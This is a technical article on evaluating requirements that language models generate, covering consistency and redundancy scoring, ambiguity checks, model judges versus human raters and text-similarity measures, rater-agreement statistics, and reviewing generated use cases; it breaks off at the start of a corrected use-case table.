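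The table leaves out consistency because the standard treats it separately, as a property of a set of requirements. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), defines a consistent set as one in which each requirement is unique and doesn't conflict or overlap with another, and the same words mean the same thing throughout.

Studies of generated requirements have not settled on a common list of quality criteria. Lourenço, Bezerra and Marques reviewed 51 papers in *Quality Evaluation of Software Functional Requirements Generated by LLMs*. They list 17 that use correctness, 15 that use completeness, 10 that use unambiguity and four that use coherence. They also found a lack of standard metrics in 42 of the papers. A correctness score of 9 in one paper may measure something quite different from a 9 in another, so evaluators should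 publish the questions they used to score the requirements along with the scores.

Raters should also be able to decline to answer. ImReq, a tool that uses a language model to check requirements against the nine characteristics, displays "undetermined" for correct, feasible and necessary if the user has supplied no project documents. A human rater who has only the text also lacks the information to judge these three characteristics.

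### Why the scores hardly separate the models

The four models in the Mess Management System study scored high on correctness and non-ambiguity, even though they found only two to five of the ten reference business rules. They scored well because they could write fluently without knowing the institute's rules.

Rating the unmatched rules too might not have helped much, because a rater can't tell from a rule's wording which institute it suits. Here is an invented example: "IF a registered student applies at least 48 hours before leaving AND will be away for at least five consecutive days, THEN the caretaker approves the refund, ELSE the caretaker rejects it." The grammar is correct, the logic is easy to follow and the limits are explicit, so a rater could reasonably give it full marks. The rule resembles the published policy at IIT Hyderabad, but it may be wrong for the dining halls in Jabalpur.

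In *QUARE* (2026), a model judge scored three requirements-generation systems from 1 to 5 on criteria from ISO 29148. All three got 5.00 for both correctness and the consistency of the set, though their verifiability scores differed, at 3.95, 3.96 and 4.96. The perfect scores may mean that the systems were equally good or that the judge was too lenient, but either way they don't help anyone choose between the systems.

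Reading the text more carefully doesn't necessarily solve this. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) compared ten OpenAI and Anthropic models with experts who had reviewed the same requirements for engineered systems. The models almost always missed the problems with necessity and correctness that the experts had found.

The ratings are still useful as a minimum standard, since a draft full of contradictions is a poor starting point even if its recall is high. To use them this way, evaluators should count and list the items that scored below 7 on any single aspect, because an analyst can't act on a difference between averages of 9.1 and 9.3.

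### Counting redundancy once

In the Mess Management System study, Claude lost marks for repetition under both consistency and precision. Counting the same flaw twice can distort a comparison between models.

Suppose two models each write a refund rule with all eight elements of the reference rule plus two extra elements. Model A's extra elements repeat conditions already in the rule. Model B adds an application fee and a limit of one refund a year, neither of which exists at the institute.

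| Measure | Model A: two repeated elements | Model B: two wrong elements |
|---|---|---|
| Element-level recall | 8/8 = 1.00 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| Element-level precision | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Consistency, out of 10 | 7 | 10 |

Model B scores higher because its invented conditions don't contradict anything else in the specification. But its rule could lead a developer to write software that charges students a fee the institute never wanted, whereas an analyst could fix model A's rule by deleting two lines.

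Evaluators can record repetition separately from contradictions. INCOSE treats repetition as a consistency problem by requiring each requirement to be unique. This is reasonable, since two copies of a rule may agree today and conflict after someone edits only one of them, but it is a risk of future inconsistency rather than an actual contradiction. Krishna and colleagues made non-redundancy a separate criterion, which a document meets if it states no requirement more than once.

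If evaluators do the same here and leave repeats out of both precision and consistency, model A has a precision of 1.00, a consistency mark of 10 and two repeated elements. Model B's precision stays at 0.80, so the model with the more serious fault has the lower precision.

### Comparing items in pairs

A low consistency mark doesn't tell an analyst which statements conflict. Evaluators can find out by comparing the items two at a time and logging every contradiction. A specification with *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 39 items in the reference make 39 × 38 / 2 = 741. These consist of:

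- 351 pairs of the same kind: 300 of use cases, 45 of business rules and 6 of workflows
- 390 pairs of different kinds: 250 of a use case and a rule, 100 of a use case and a workflow, and 40 of a rule and a workflow.

Checking every pair would take more than 12 hours at a minute per pair. Most pairs contain unrelated items, however, so evaluators can start by grouping the items that affect the same decision, status or quantity. For example, nine items that mention refund requests make only 36 pairs.

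Each entry in the log should contain the IDs of both items, the exact words that conflict, a case where both apply, and the outcome each requires. Suppose a use case lets students cancel a refund request until the caretaker decides, but a business rule bars changes to any request that is "Under Review". The case could be a student who applies on Monday and tries to cancel on Tuesday, before the caretaker has looked at the request. The use case requires the system to cancel the request, while the rule requires it to refuse. The evaluator should check the rule's exception field before logging this as a contradiction, because an exception for cancellations would resolve it.

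*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models repeatedly flagged two passages that seemed to conflict while missing a nearby exception. Two methods that gave a model the whole specification at once found no valid inconsistencies. Another method, which grouped related rules and asked directly for inconsistencies, produced 221 candidates, of which three were valid. The study's own system reduced false reports by requiring a concrete case, an argument that nobody could satisfy both rules in that case, and an argument that the surrounding text didn't resolve the conflict. It cost $11.12 per valid inconsistency, compared with $15.82 for asking directly.

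Some contradictions involve three items and don't show up in any pair. For example:

- A refund request must include a leave letter.
- The warden issues leave letters on the day of departure.
- Students must submit refund requests at least one day before departure.

A student could comply with any two of these, but not all three. Following a few cases from start to finish is a good way to find such problems.

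The more items a model writes, the more pairs of items can contradict each other. GPT-4o's 35 items make 595 pairs, while Claude's 60 make 1,770, about three times as many. A model that writes very little will look consistent, so evaluators should report contradictions together with the number of items and their recall.

### Two readings and a case

Two raters can easily disagree over whether a sentence deserves 7 or 9 for clarity. It is easier to check a claim of ambiguity if the rater has to write down two readings and a case in which they lead to different outcomes. The reference's own refund rule fails this test because of its unbracketed AND and OR. Here are three simpler examples:

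| Text | One reading | Another reading | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students must request special food at least three days in advance | At least 72 hours before the meal | No later than the third calendar day before the meal | A request at 8 p.m. on Monday for lunch on Thursday |
| A student may claim one refund a month | One in each calendar month | One in any period of 30 days | Claims on March 31 and April 1 |
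| "Ability for the user to send, receive, and delete e-mail and attachments" | Deleting an email also deletes its attachments | The user can delete an attachment and keep the email | A user wants to remove a large file but keep the message |

DeepSeek V3 suggested the requirement about special food in the Mess Management System study, and the one about monthly refunds is invented. Inthongsuk and colleagues use the email requirement to demonstrate ImReq. The tool, whose default model is GPT-5.4, failed it on several characteristics but passed it as unambiguous. That verdict is doubtful, and asking for a second reading of the requirement might have exposed the problem.

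Evaluators can also search for words that often make requirements unclear. INCOSE advises against vague terms such as "several", "appropriate" and "reasonable" and against escape clauses such as "if necessary" and "where possible". A program can find these in seconds, but it would miss the problem with "three days in advance", which contains none of them.

A term such as "valid reason" has an unclear boundary, even though it may not have two distinct readings. The evaluator can still write a case, such as a student going home for a cousin's wedding, and check whether the text makes clear if that reason is valid. If it doesn't, the specification needs to define the term or state that the caretaker has discretion.

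INCOSE defines a requirement as "unambiguous" if all intended audiences interpret it the same way. Raters with the same background may share an interpretation that others don't, so it helps to have a caretaker and a developer separately write down the outcome of the same ten cases. If they disagree on three, the evaluators can examine the passages that apply to those cases.

### Having models implement the specification

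Another way to test a specification is to give it to several programmers and see whether they build the same thing. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (August 2026), Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych tried this with language models as the programmers. Their specification consisted of 18 documents about moving a database from Oracle to PostgreSQL. They counted a decision as determined if every implementation that followed the specification would make it the same way.

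Agreement between models only estimates this, because models may agree for other reasons. Grynets and colleagues therefore kept the panel of models fixed and added a control in which the models received no specification. Their pilot used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The larger test had 75 pieces of database code to convert, plus a separate set of 20 for checking behavior against a running Oracle database.

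| Measure | No specification | Full specification |
|---|---|---|
| Code that loaded without errors, two models | 72.0% | 97.3% |
| Code that loaded without errors, three models | 60.0% | 88.0% |
| Agreement between two models | 83.2% | 79.7% |
| Agreement between three models | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Data checks that matched Oracle | 19 of 42 | 19 of 42 |

The specification helped the models produce code that loads, but it had no clear effect on agreement and didn't increase the number of correct data checks. Without the control, the 83.8% agreement could have been mistaken for evidence that the specification was clear.

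Even without the specification, the models often agreed because they shared programming conventions, probably learned in training. On error codes, they agreed every time, with or without the specification. Two models asked to build a refund form would probably both show an error for a blank field, even if no requirement mentioned it. But they have no common convention for the longest absence that qualifies for a refund. If one chose 15 days and the other 30 without a specification, and both chose 20 with it, the specification would be the likely reason they agreed.

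Evaluators can sort each decision in this way:

| Without the specification | With the specification | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree | Models agree | Shared habit, so the agreement reveals little about the text |
| Models differ | Models agree | The text settled the decision |
| Models agree | Models differ | The text introduced a choice or confused them |
| Models differ | Models differ | The text left the decision open, or at least one model ignored it |

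In the study, agreement among the models fell from 89% to 52% because one rule offered options instead of choosing one. Evaluators must also check whether the models obeyed the text, since agreement rose after one revision because the models were all ignoring the same rule. A rule that all the models follow may still be wrong.

This method needs repeated runs. Grynets and colleagues repeated the test three times on 25 of the pieces of code, and the difference between the specification and control conditions typically varied by 14.4 percentage points. A 0.7-point rise in agreement is too small to distinguish from that variation. The 25-point gain in the share of code that loaded was well above that measure's variation of about 13 points.

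The study also provides some evidence that repeating a rule can do harm. Models followed one rule 42% of the time when it appeared only in the main decision table, 23% when it appeared only in a paragraph at the end, and 34% when it appeared in both places. Almost all of this effect came from one of the two models, so it may not hold for other models.

All these results come from one specification, written for the study, in a field with strong conventions. A dining hall's refund limits are much harder to guess than rules that follow such conventions, so a specification could raise agreement more in that setting. Evaluators who test this should give the control group the problem statement and compare the outcomes of specific cases rather than the wording of the code.

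### Asking or guessing

A generated requirement can be clear because the model guessed. For example, an invented limit of 15 days may score higher for non-ambiguity than a placeholder that rightly leaves the number to the institute. To measure such guessing, evaluators need to examine how the model handles unclear input.

Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, did so in October 2025. They gave seven models 12 deliberately unclear sentences about loan applications, farm subsidies and insurance claims, and told them to ask for clarification when necessary. The task was to turn each sentence into formal rules about which activities may or must occur, and in what order. There were four possible outcomes:

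- The model asked a relevant question.
- The model asked a question that missed the problem.
- The model returned no rules and asked nothing.
- The model wrote rules without asking.

OpenAI's o3 did best, either asking a relevant question or declining to write a rule in nearly every case. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes asked good questions, but were less consistent. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 did worse than the Gemini models. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and GPT-4.1 Nano did worst, regularly writing rules despite the ambiguity. All of these models were old by December 2026, so the categories will stay useful longer than the ranking.

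One of the sentences limited "receiving an objection" to once per claim, although the process had two types of objection. The limit could apply to each type separately or to both together. A claim with one objection of each type would meet the limit under the first reading and break it under the second. Three other sentences were not ambiguous in this way. Two referred to activities that didn't exist, and the third set a clear limit of two occurrences, for which the models had no rule template. Evaluators who reuse the method should report ambiguity, false information and format limitations separately.

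In a case study at UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, a question from the o3 model clarified an expert's description of how the agency handles claims. The expert had said that the agency unblocks a certain kind of blocked claim once the client supplies missing information. The model asked whether this always happened, and the expert replied that a case could end with the claim still blocked. The resulting rules required a block before any unblocking, but did not require every blocked claim to be unblocked. The model also flagged an activity the expert had mentioned that didn't exist, and the expert confirmed the mistake.

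Telling a model to flag uncertainty may not be enough to make it identify ambiguities reliably. Grynets and colleagues told two models to stop and report undecided points instead of guessing, but the precision of the models' lists of ambiguities hardly changed, at about 0.35 for one and 0.37 for the other. In a requirements evaluation, planting a few known gaps in the problem statement is therefore better, with a count of how many the model asks about, leaves open or fills with an invented answer.

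## Human raters, model judges and text-similarity measures

A score can come from people, from a model judge, or from a program that measures how closely a generated text resembles the reference. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi et al., 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, money and specialist knowledge it takes. The other two methods take less time and money, but evaluators need some human scores to check whether those methods work.

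### Blinding and independent scores

Blinding means hiding from the raters which model wrote each text. Gupta and colleagues removed the models' names, shuffled the outputs and gave them arbitrary identifiers. This doesn't hide a model's style, so a rater who has read several of Claude's long use cases may recognize the next one. Style can also affect scores. According to Baltes and colleagues, crowdworkers flag fewer errors in text with an assertive tone, and both people and model judges tend to prefer richly formatted answers, whether or not the answers are correct. Putting all the outputs in a common template removes some of these differences in style.

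Raters also need to be independent, meaning that each one scores the items without seeing anyone else's marks. For numerical scores, a common measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the items. One version for two raters is:

ICC = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + *W*)

*B* is twice the variance of the items' average scores. *W* is half the squared difference between the two raters' scores for an item, averaged over all the items. In this invented example, a second rater scores four use cases independently, then sees the first rater's marks and moves halfway toward each one:

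| Use case | First rater | Second rater, independently | Second rater, after seeing the first rater's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

With the independent scores, *B* is 2.83 and *W* is 1.25, so the ICC is 0.39. With the revised scores, *B* is 4.38 and *W* is 0.31, so the ICC rises to 0.87, even though the two people still understand the use cases as differently as before.

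Gupta and colleagues report an ICC of 0.82, which they describe as a significant level of agreement, between the first two authors' scores and the scores that two colleagues finalized after reviewing them. This shows that the reviewers changed most scores little, which is weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the ICC is based on scores from before or after the two groups discussed their disagreements. The raters may well have agreed closely from the start, but the study doesn't report a figure that would show this.

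A single ICC for a whole study can also hide differences between criteria. If one rater scores four items 9, 10, 9 and 10 and another scores them 10, 9, 9 and 10, they never differ by more than a point, but the ICC is only 0.14 because the scores hardly vary from item to item. Correctness scores in the Mess Management System study were nearly all high, so their ICC could have been low even if the raters agreed closely. It is better to report the ICC for each criterion along with the average difference in points between raters.

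Baltes and colleagues describe a procedure for getting reliable independent scores. Two or three experts score a small group of items together and write down the rules they used. They then score further groups separately, measuring their agreement after each one, discussing the differences and updating the rules. The usual target is a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions, and researchers should discard data with values below 0.667. Once the experts have stayed above the target for two or three groups, one of them can score the rest alone.

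### Raters with help from a language model

Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, tested whether a chatbot can help a rater find flaws. They published the results in August 2026 but ran the sessions in May 2025, using ChatGPT with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Thirty-four bachelor's students in computer engineering searched the requirements of two simple video games for nine kinds of "smell", a sign of a possible defect such as a vague pronoun, optional wording or a pair of conflicting numbers. They labeled each smell harmful or harmless. The experiment used a crossover design, so every student worked both with and without ChatGPT, but in different orders. Half the students inspected 40 requirements for the game Arkanoid without ChatGPT and, a week later, 39 requirements for Snake with it. The other half used ChatGPT for Arkanoid but not for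 Snake.

Students working alone had an F1 about 8% higher for detecting smells than students using ChatGPT. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this is modest evidence that ChatGPT hurt detection, but there was no sign that it helped. It also didn't save time, and it made almost no difference to how well students judged the severity of the smells they correctly found.

Broccia and colleagues also report that students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between sessions, and those who started with it by about 7%. They suggest that early use of ChatGPT slows learning. This is harder to establish, because the students who started without ChatGPT used it in the second session, when the others no longer had it. The statistical model adjusts for this, but two groups and two sessions are too few to clearly separate slower learning from the direct effect of ChatGPT.

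The answer key also affects what the result means, because it counts "The snake must not collide with any side of the board" as a smell, though a harmless one, for being a negative sentence. A student who followed sensible advice to ignore that sentence would have scored lower on accuracy. The participants were also novices, and experienced analysts may use a model's suggestions better.

Raters in a requirements evaluation should make their first pass without a model. They can then use one to look for things they missed, and record which scores changed. This matters more if their scores will be used to test a model judge, because raters who had consulted a similar model would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

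### Three kinds of score for the same documents

*Agent4RE* lets readers directly compare human, model and text-similarity scores. Its benchmark, RE-E2E, contains 50 human-written software requirements specifications, 30 in the IEEE 830 format and 20 in the newer IEEE 29148 format. They average about 3,600 tokens (words or parts of words). Annotators wrote a short project description for each document, and eight models generated a specification from it: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 4B. Each model was tested with five procedures: prompting alone, an earlier system of cooperating agents called iReDev, and three versions of Agent4RE.

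Five measures compared the generated text with the reference:

- BLEU-1 is the share of words in the generated text that also occur in the reference.
- ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- METEOR also accepts synonyms and different word endings, and lowers the score if the word order differs.
- BERTScore compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, for individual words.
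- Sentence-BERT compares embeddings of longer passages.

Word-overlap measures can score a wrong statement higher than a correct one. If the reference is "The caretaker approves the refund request," the output "The caretaker rejects the refund request" shares five of the six words in the same order, for a ROUGE-L of 0.83. "The caretaker grants the student's claim" has the right meaning but shares only three words, for a ROUGE-L of 0.50.

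GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash also acted as judges, grading each document from 1 to 4. Three software engineers graded the documents on the same scale, using the judges' instructions and their own criteria. The table shows part of the results for Agent4RE's sequential workflow, which includes the simulated interview but not the round of revision. The last row gives each measure's rank correlation with the engineers' scores, calculated from the published averages.

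| Model that wrote the documents | ROUGE-L | Sentence-BERT | GPT-4.1 as judge | GPT-5 as judge | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.098 | 0.370 | 3.94 | 2.76 | 2.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.137 | 0.396 | 4.00 | 2.66 | 2.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.142 | 0.372 | 3.58 | 2.28 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.171 | 0.414 | 3.28 | 2.10 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.129 | 0.325 | 3.48 | 2.14 | 2.36 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.393 | 3.48 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
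| Gemma 4 4B | 0.126 | 0.296 | 2.32 | 1.72 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.123 | 0.336 | 2.34 | 1.54 | 2.01 |
| Rank correlation with engineers | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.98 | |

ROUGE-L ranked GPT-5 last, below Llama 3.1 8B, although the engineers rated GPT-5 best and Llama worst. The same reversal occurred when the models also revised their drafts. After revision, Llama's documents averaged 560 tokens, far shorter than the references, while GPT-5's averaged 4,680. BERTScore did no better, with a rank correlation of 0.14. It scored all eight models between 0.803 and 0.823, so it barely distinguished them.

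METEOR did much better, with a correlation of 0.88, about as good as GPT-4.1 as a judge. But four of the models are large and four are small, so any measure that separates the two groups will correlate well with the engineers' scores. Among the four small models, METEOR ranked Llama second and Ministral last, while the engineers ranked Ministral second and Llama last.

The BLEU-1 figures are hard to believe and probably measure something other than what the paper describes. GPT-5's 0.011 would mean that only about one word in a hundred also appeared in the reference, but common words such as "the" and "system" should produce far more overlap between two English specifications. BLEU's usual penalty for short texts can't explain the low score in the version with revision, where GPT-5's documents were longer than the references on average and scored only 0.008.

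The model judges ranked the models much as the engineers did, but their scores differed widely. For GPT-5's documents, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 3.94 and GPT-5 gave 2.76, compared with 2.92 from the engineers. GPT-4.1 also gave a perfect 4 to all 50 of its own documents, which the engineers scored at 2.84. A team that used GPT-4.1 as its judge might conclude that no analyst needed to check those documents.

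A judge that ranks models well may still fail to detect an improvement in the procedure. With GPT-4o as the writer, adding engineers' hints to Agent4RE's round of revision raised the average human rating from 2.82 to 3.02, but the scores from all four model judges fell. The judges may have missed a real improvement. However, the hints came from people who could see the reference, and the human raters already knew the specifications from preparing the dataset, so they may have favored drafts with a familiar structure. The hints also raised GPT-4o's ROUGE-L from 0.144 to 0.200, which suggests that they moved the text closer to the reference.

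The human scores are an imperfect standard. The three engineers who gave them each had two to three years of industry experience, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between them and doesn't mention blinding.

### Setting a similarity threshold

Text similarity works better for short statements, such as single requirements, if evaluators first check what a given score means. Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, did this for user stories, which are one-sentence requirements of the form "As a parent, I want to enroll my children so that they can attend camp." They scored the similarity of stories by comparing their embeddings, with identical texts scoring 1. Three people then judged whether pairs of stories had the same meaning, without seeing the scores.

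| Similarity | Pairs with the same meaning, according to at least two people |
|---|---|
| 0.85 to 1 | 19 of 20 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 10 of 20 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 2 of 60 |

A pair scoring above 0.85 is almost certainly a match, but 15 of the 34 matches scored lower. The threshold can therefore change the results considerably. At 0.80, Grok and Llama 3.1 405B each covered 81% of the reference stories, but at 0.85, Grok covered 43% and Llama 64%. Evaluators could accept pairs above 0.85 automatically, have someone read those between 0.75 and 0.85, and check a sample of the rest. They would need to repeat the calibration for business rules, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

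### Judges with a codebook

Quattrocchi and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence in favor of model judges. Three of them independently rated 153 user stories without knowing who had written them. Experts had written 53, students 50 and GPT-3.5 50. They scored each story from 1 (unacceptable) to 3 (good) on the specificity of the feature, the clarity of the reason, a focus on the problem instead of a solution, clear language and internal consistency. The researchers then resolved their disagreements about the ratings and compiled their rules and examples into a codebook.

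Under the codebook, a story scores 3 for clarity of reason if it states why the user wants the feature, 2 if it only implies the reason and 1 if it gives none. Ten models rated the same stories with no codebook, a summary of it or the full text.

The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two raters always agree. Before the researchers settled their differences, their average agreement with one another was between 0.74 and 0.78. Claude 3 Opus agreed with the final human ratings at 0.81 without the codebook, 0.83 with the summary and 0.87 with the full version. But GPT-4's agreement fell from 0.85 with the summary to 0.78 with the full codebook.

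These figures make the judges look somewhat better than they were. The calculation ignored disagreements between ratings of 2 and 3, so it mainly tested whether a judge could tell acceptable stories from unacceptable ones. The models also had an easier test than the researchers, because the models were compared with agreed ratings while each researcher was compared with another researcher's first attempt. The codebook came from discussions of the same 153 stories, so the judges' rules were already fitted to the test stories. Testing the judges on new stories would give a fairer estimate.

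Agreement also depended on the criterion. With the full codebook, Claude 3 Opus reached 0.97 on internal consistency but only 0.72 on focus on the problem, where no other model scored higher. Internal consistency is easier to check in a single sentence than in a workflow with thirteen activities, so agreement may be lower for longer requirements.

The researchers then had Claude 3 Opus rate almost 14,000 stories written by all ten models, including its own. It rejected 17% of its own stories, the lowest share for any model, and 77% of GPT-3.5's. The researchers acknowledge that Claude may have favored its own work, but it gave slightly higher average scores to Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Flash than to itself. They couldn't test for this bias with the 153 stories, because Claude had written none of them.

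### Why yes-or-no criteria may work better

*Agent4RE* asked its judges for a single grade that balanced similarity to the reference against the quality of the document. A clear, complete specification of slightly the wrong system could get a 2 or a 3, depending on which the judge considered more important. Someone who disagrees with the grade can't tell which requirement caused it.

Judges in *SLR-Eval*, which tests how well models review design proposals, instead decided whether an output satisfied each of many separate criteria. Each criterion covers one point and specifies which near misses earn no credit. The judge also has to identify the part of the output that supports its decision and justify it in at most 40 words. For the refund rule, evaluators could write:

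- Does the rule give the decision to the caretaker? (Naming the warden or "the administration" earns no credit.)
- Does the rule reject requests from students who aren't registered for meals?
- Does the rule let the caretaker exceed the limit when a student supplies further documents?

Two people checked the method by independently making 852 such decisions about 28 outputs, and they agreed with each other 89.6% of the time. Single judgments by GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time on average.

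Most of the answers were "no", so some of this agreement would occur by chance. The two people answered "yes" 27.7% and 32.3% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.277 × 0.323 + 0.723 × 0.677 = 0.579, and kappa is:

(0.896 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579) = 0.75

Three models each judged every criterion three times. The individual judgments had an average kappa of 0.74. The majority of the nine judgments agreed with one person 92.4% of the time and with the other 89.7% of the time.

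Most of the panel's remaining errors were failures to give credit. It credited 22.4% of the criteria, fewer than either person did. In the 763 cases where the two people agreed, the panel disagreed with them 32 times, always by withholding credit. The judges may have been strict because their instructions ruled out credit for partial coverage or for anything the text didn't state. This bias makes recall look too low, even when overall agreement is high.

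The form of the question may explain only part of the difference between the two studies, because the judges in SLR-Eval were also newer models and had a different task. To isolate the effect of the question's form, the same judges would have to score the same specifications using both forms, and neither study does that.

A yes-or-no question also isn't enough by itself. The early study of Llama 2 as a judge asked whether each requirement had qualities such as being complete or unambiguous. According to Baltes and colleagues, the model's answers agreed moderately with experts' on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones. Answering "Is this requirement complete?" requires a broad judgment, while answering "Does it name the caretaker?" only requires careful reading. In SLR-Eval, experts had already made the difficult judgments when they reviewed the original proposals.

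### Validating a judge before relying on it

He et al. list several known biases in model judges, including preferences for longer answers, answers in a certain position and AI-generated text. They also describe one study which found that text-similarity measures matched human opinions of code summaries better than model judges did, and another which found the reverse. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a judge that worked elsewhere will work on their specifications.

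Agreement between several judges isn't enough either, because models can share the same mistake. A small trial against human decisions is more informative:

1. Write the criteria with people who know the system, including rules for near misses.
2. Draw a sample that covers every model and each form of requirement, with plenty of both "yes" and "no" cases.
3. Have two people label the sample independently, without seeing the judge's answers, and measure how often they agree.
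4. Use half of the sample to improve the judge's instructions and the other half to test them.
5. Report separately how often the judge gives credit for something absent and how often it misses something present.
6. Alter a few outputs on purpose. Repeating a paragraph shouldn't earn more credit, but changing "caretaker" to "warden" should lose some.
7. Compare the error rates for each model's output, especially if the judge comes from the same company as one of the models.
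8. Record the judge's version and settings, and repeat the test if either changes.

Baltes and colleagues note that studies in related fields commonly use 100 comparisons and give little justification for that number. If a judge agrees with people on 90 out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval for the agreement rate is about 83% to 94%. The uncertainty is larger than this when many decisions concern the same document.

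Evaluators can also use the error rates to correct a judge's results. If the judge credits a share *q* of all the elements, a share *s* of those that are really present and a share *f* of those that are absent, the estimated true share is:

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a model judge marks as present 80% of the elements that human raters found in the sample and 5% of those they didn't. If it marks 50% of the elements in the full set as present, the corrected estimate of the share present is (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 60%. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the full set as in the sample. If it misses a larger share of the elements in GPT-4o's brief use cases than in Claude's detailed ones, each model needs its own correction.

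## Checking generated use cases

A generated use case can match one in the reference and still contain faults that a developer would build into the software. The best order for checking a use case is the one that *Writing Effective Use Cases* (Cockburn, 2001) recommends for writing it: first the primary actor and the goal, then the main flow, then the conditions that can interrupt it, and finally the steps for handling those conditions. An evaluator who works in this order won't spend time correcting the steps of a use case that nobody needs.

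Here is an invented model's attempt at the refund use case, with faults at every stage:

| Field | Model's version |
|---|---|
| Name | Fill in the refund form |
| Actors | Priya, a busy final-year student; the refund process |
| Preconditions | The student has a valid login and is registered for meals |
| Main flow | 1. The student logs in. 2. The student clicks the blue button at the top right. 3. The student enters the reason and dates. 4. The system checks the form. 5. The system saves the details. |
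| Alternate flow | If there is a problem, the system shows an error |
| Postcondition | The student has received the refund |

### Actors and goals

"Priya" is too specific as an actor, because any registered student can apply. A developer might also wonder whether final-year students have special rights. The refund process is part of the software, so it can't be an actor, although a separate system such as a bank's payment service could be.

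Stadler, Katins and colleagues (2025), in *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software*, asked 30 user-experience professionals and 30 laypeople to write user scenarios, which are short narratives about a person's work and the problems software could solve. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, then turned the scenarios into use cases. It made two kinds of mistake when naming actors. It copied descriptions of people from the scenarios, such as "Sarah, the busy professional" and "Researcher working in quantum chemistry", and it listed "System process" as an actor for a scenario that mentioned a back-end process.

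The model also invented an actor. One scenario required blockchain security without mentioning any staff, and the model treated the user as a security expert. This kind of error is harder to notice because the actor is plausible. Evaluators can catch it by looking for the sentence in the problem statement that supports each actor and asking the system's owner about any actor without one.

In Anda's *Empirical Studies of Construction and Application of Use Case Models* (2003), typical errors by software engineering students included leaving out external systems and listing several actors with exactly the same goals. Evaluators should therefore check for both missing and surplus actors, and merge any that have the same goals.

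The next check is whether the actor would want the goal for its own sake. Cockburn's *Use Case Template* (1998) requires the name to be the goal, as a short active verb phrase, and distinguishes three levels. For the dining halls, they could be:

- Summary: get fees back for an absence, which also involves the caretaker and may take days.
- Primary task: apply for a refund, which a student can finish in a few minutes.
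- Subfunction: fill in the form, which is useful only as part of the application.

The model presents a subfunction as a full use case. A student who only filled in the form would have gained nothing.

A use case can also describe something real that the new software doesn't need to do. In the study by Stadler and colleagues, a teacher who wanted to spend less time on administration mentioned opening Canvas, a teaching platform, at the start of the day. The model turned this into a use case called "Opening Canvas for Lesson Preparation". It was accurate, so a rater checking only for false statements would have passed it.

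Despite these errors, the generated use cases averaged 86.05 out of 100 on a ten-item checklist that included whether the actors and use cases were correct. Stadler and colleagues give examples of the errors but don't report how often they occurred, so it is unclear whether a few use cases were useless or many had small faults.

### Steps, failure paths and end conditions

An evaluator can check the main flow by following the steps literally and seeing whether the actor achieves the goal stated in the use case's name. In the model's version, the student never submits anything. The system saves the details, but no request reaches the caretaker.

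Step 2 is also wrong to specify a blue button, a design decision that nobody asked the model to make. Cockburn advises writers to state what the actor intends and leave out details of the user interface. "The student opens the refund section" would leave the designer free to use a menu.

To check failure paths, the evaluator goes through the main flow again and considers what could stop each step. A usable alternate flow states the condition, the step where it can occur, what happens next, and whether the actor returns to the main flow or stops. "If there is a problem, the system shows an error" gives almost none of these details and doesn't cover a student who already has a request pending.

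Any step in which the system checks something needs a path for when the check fails. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Normalized Use-Case Specifications on Traceability* (Shi, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) includes a use case by Qwen3-Max-Instruct that lacks one. In it, a program requests information from a security server. According to the precondition, the server has already authenticated the program, but in step 2 the server validates the program's credentials. Either step 2 is unnecessary or the use case needs an alternate flow for invalid credentials.

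A template with a place for alternate flows probably helps. Anda compared three kinds of guidelines for students writing use cases. The median number of alternate flows (which she calls variations) was two for teams with a template, one for teams with style advice, and zero for teams with only basic instructions.

The last check is whether each postcondition follows from the steps. For example, the postcondition "The student has received the refund" doesn't follow if the caretaker hasn't seen the request yet. Cockburn's template has one field for the state of the world after success and another for its state if the actor abandons the goal. Models can easily neglect the second field, so evaluators should look for it separately.

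### The corrected use case

| Field | Corrected version |
|---|---|
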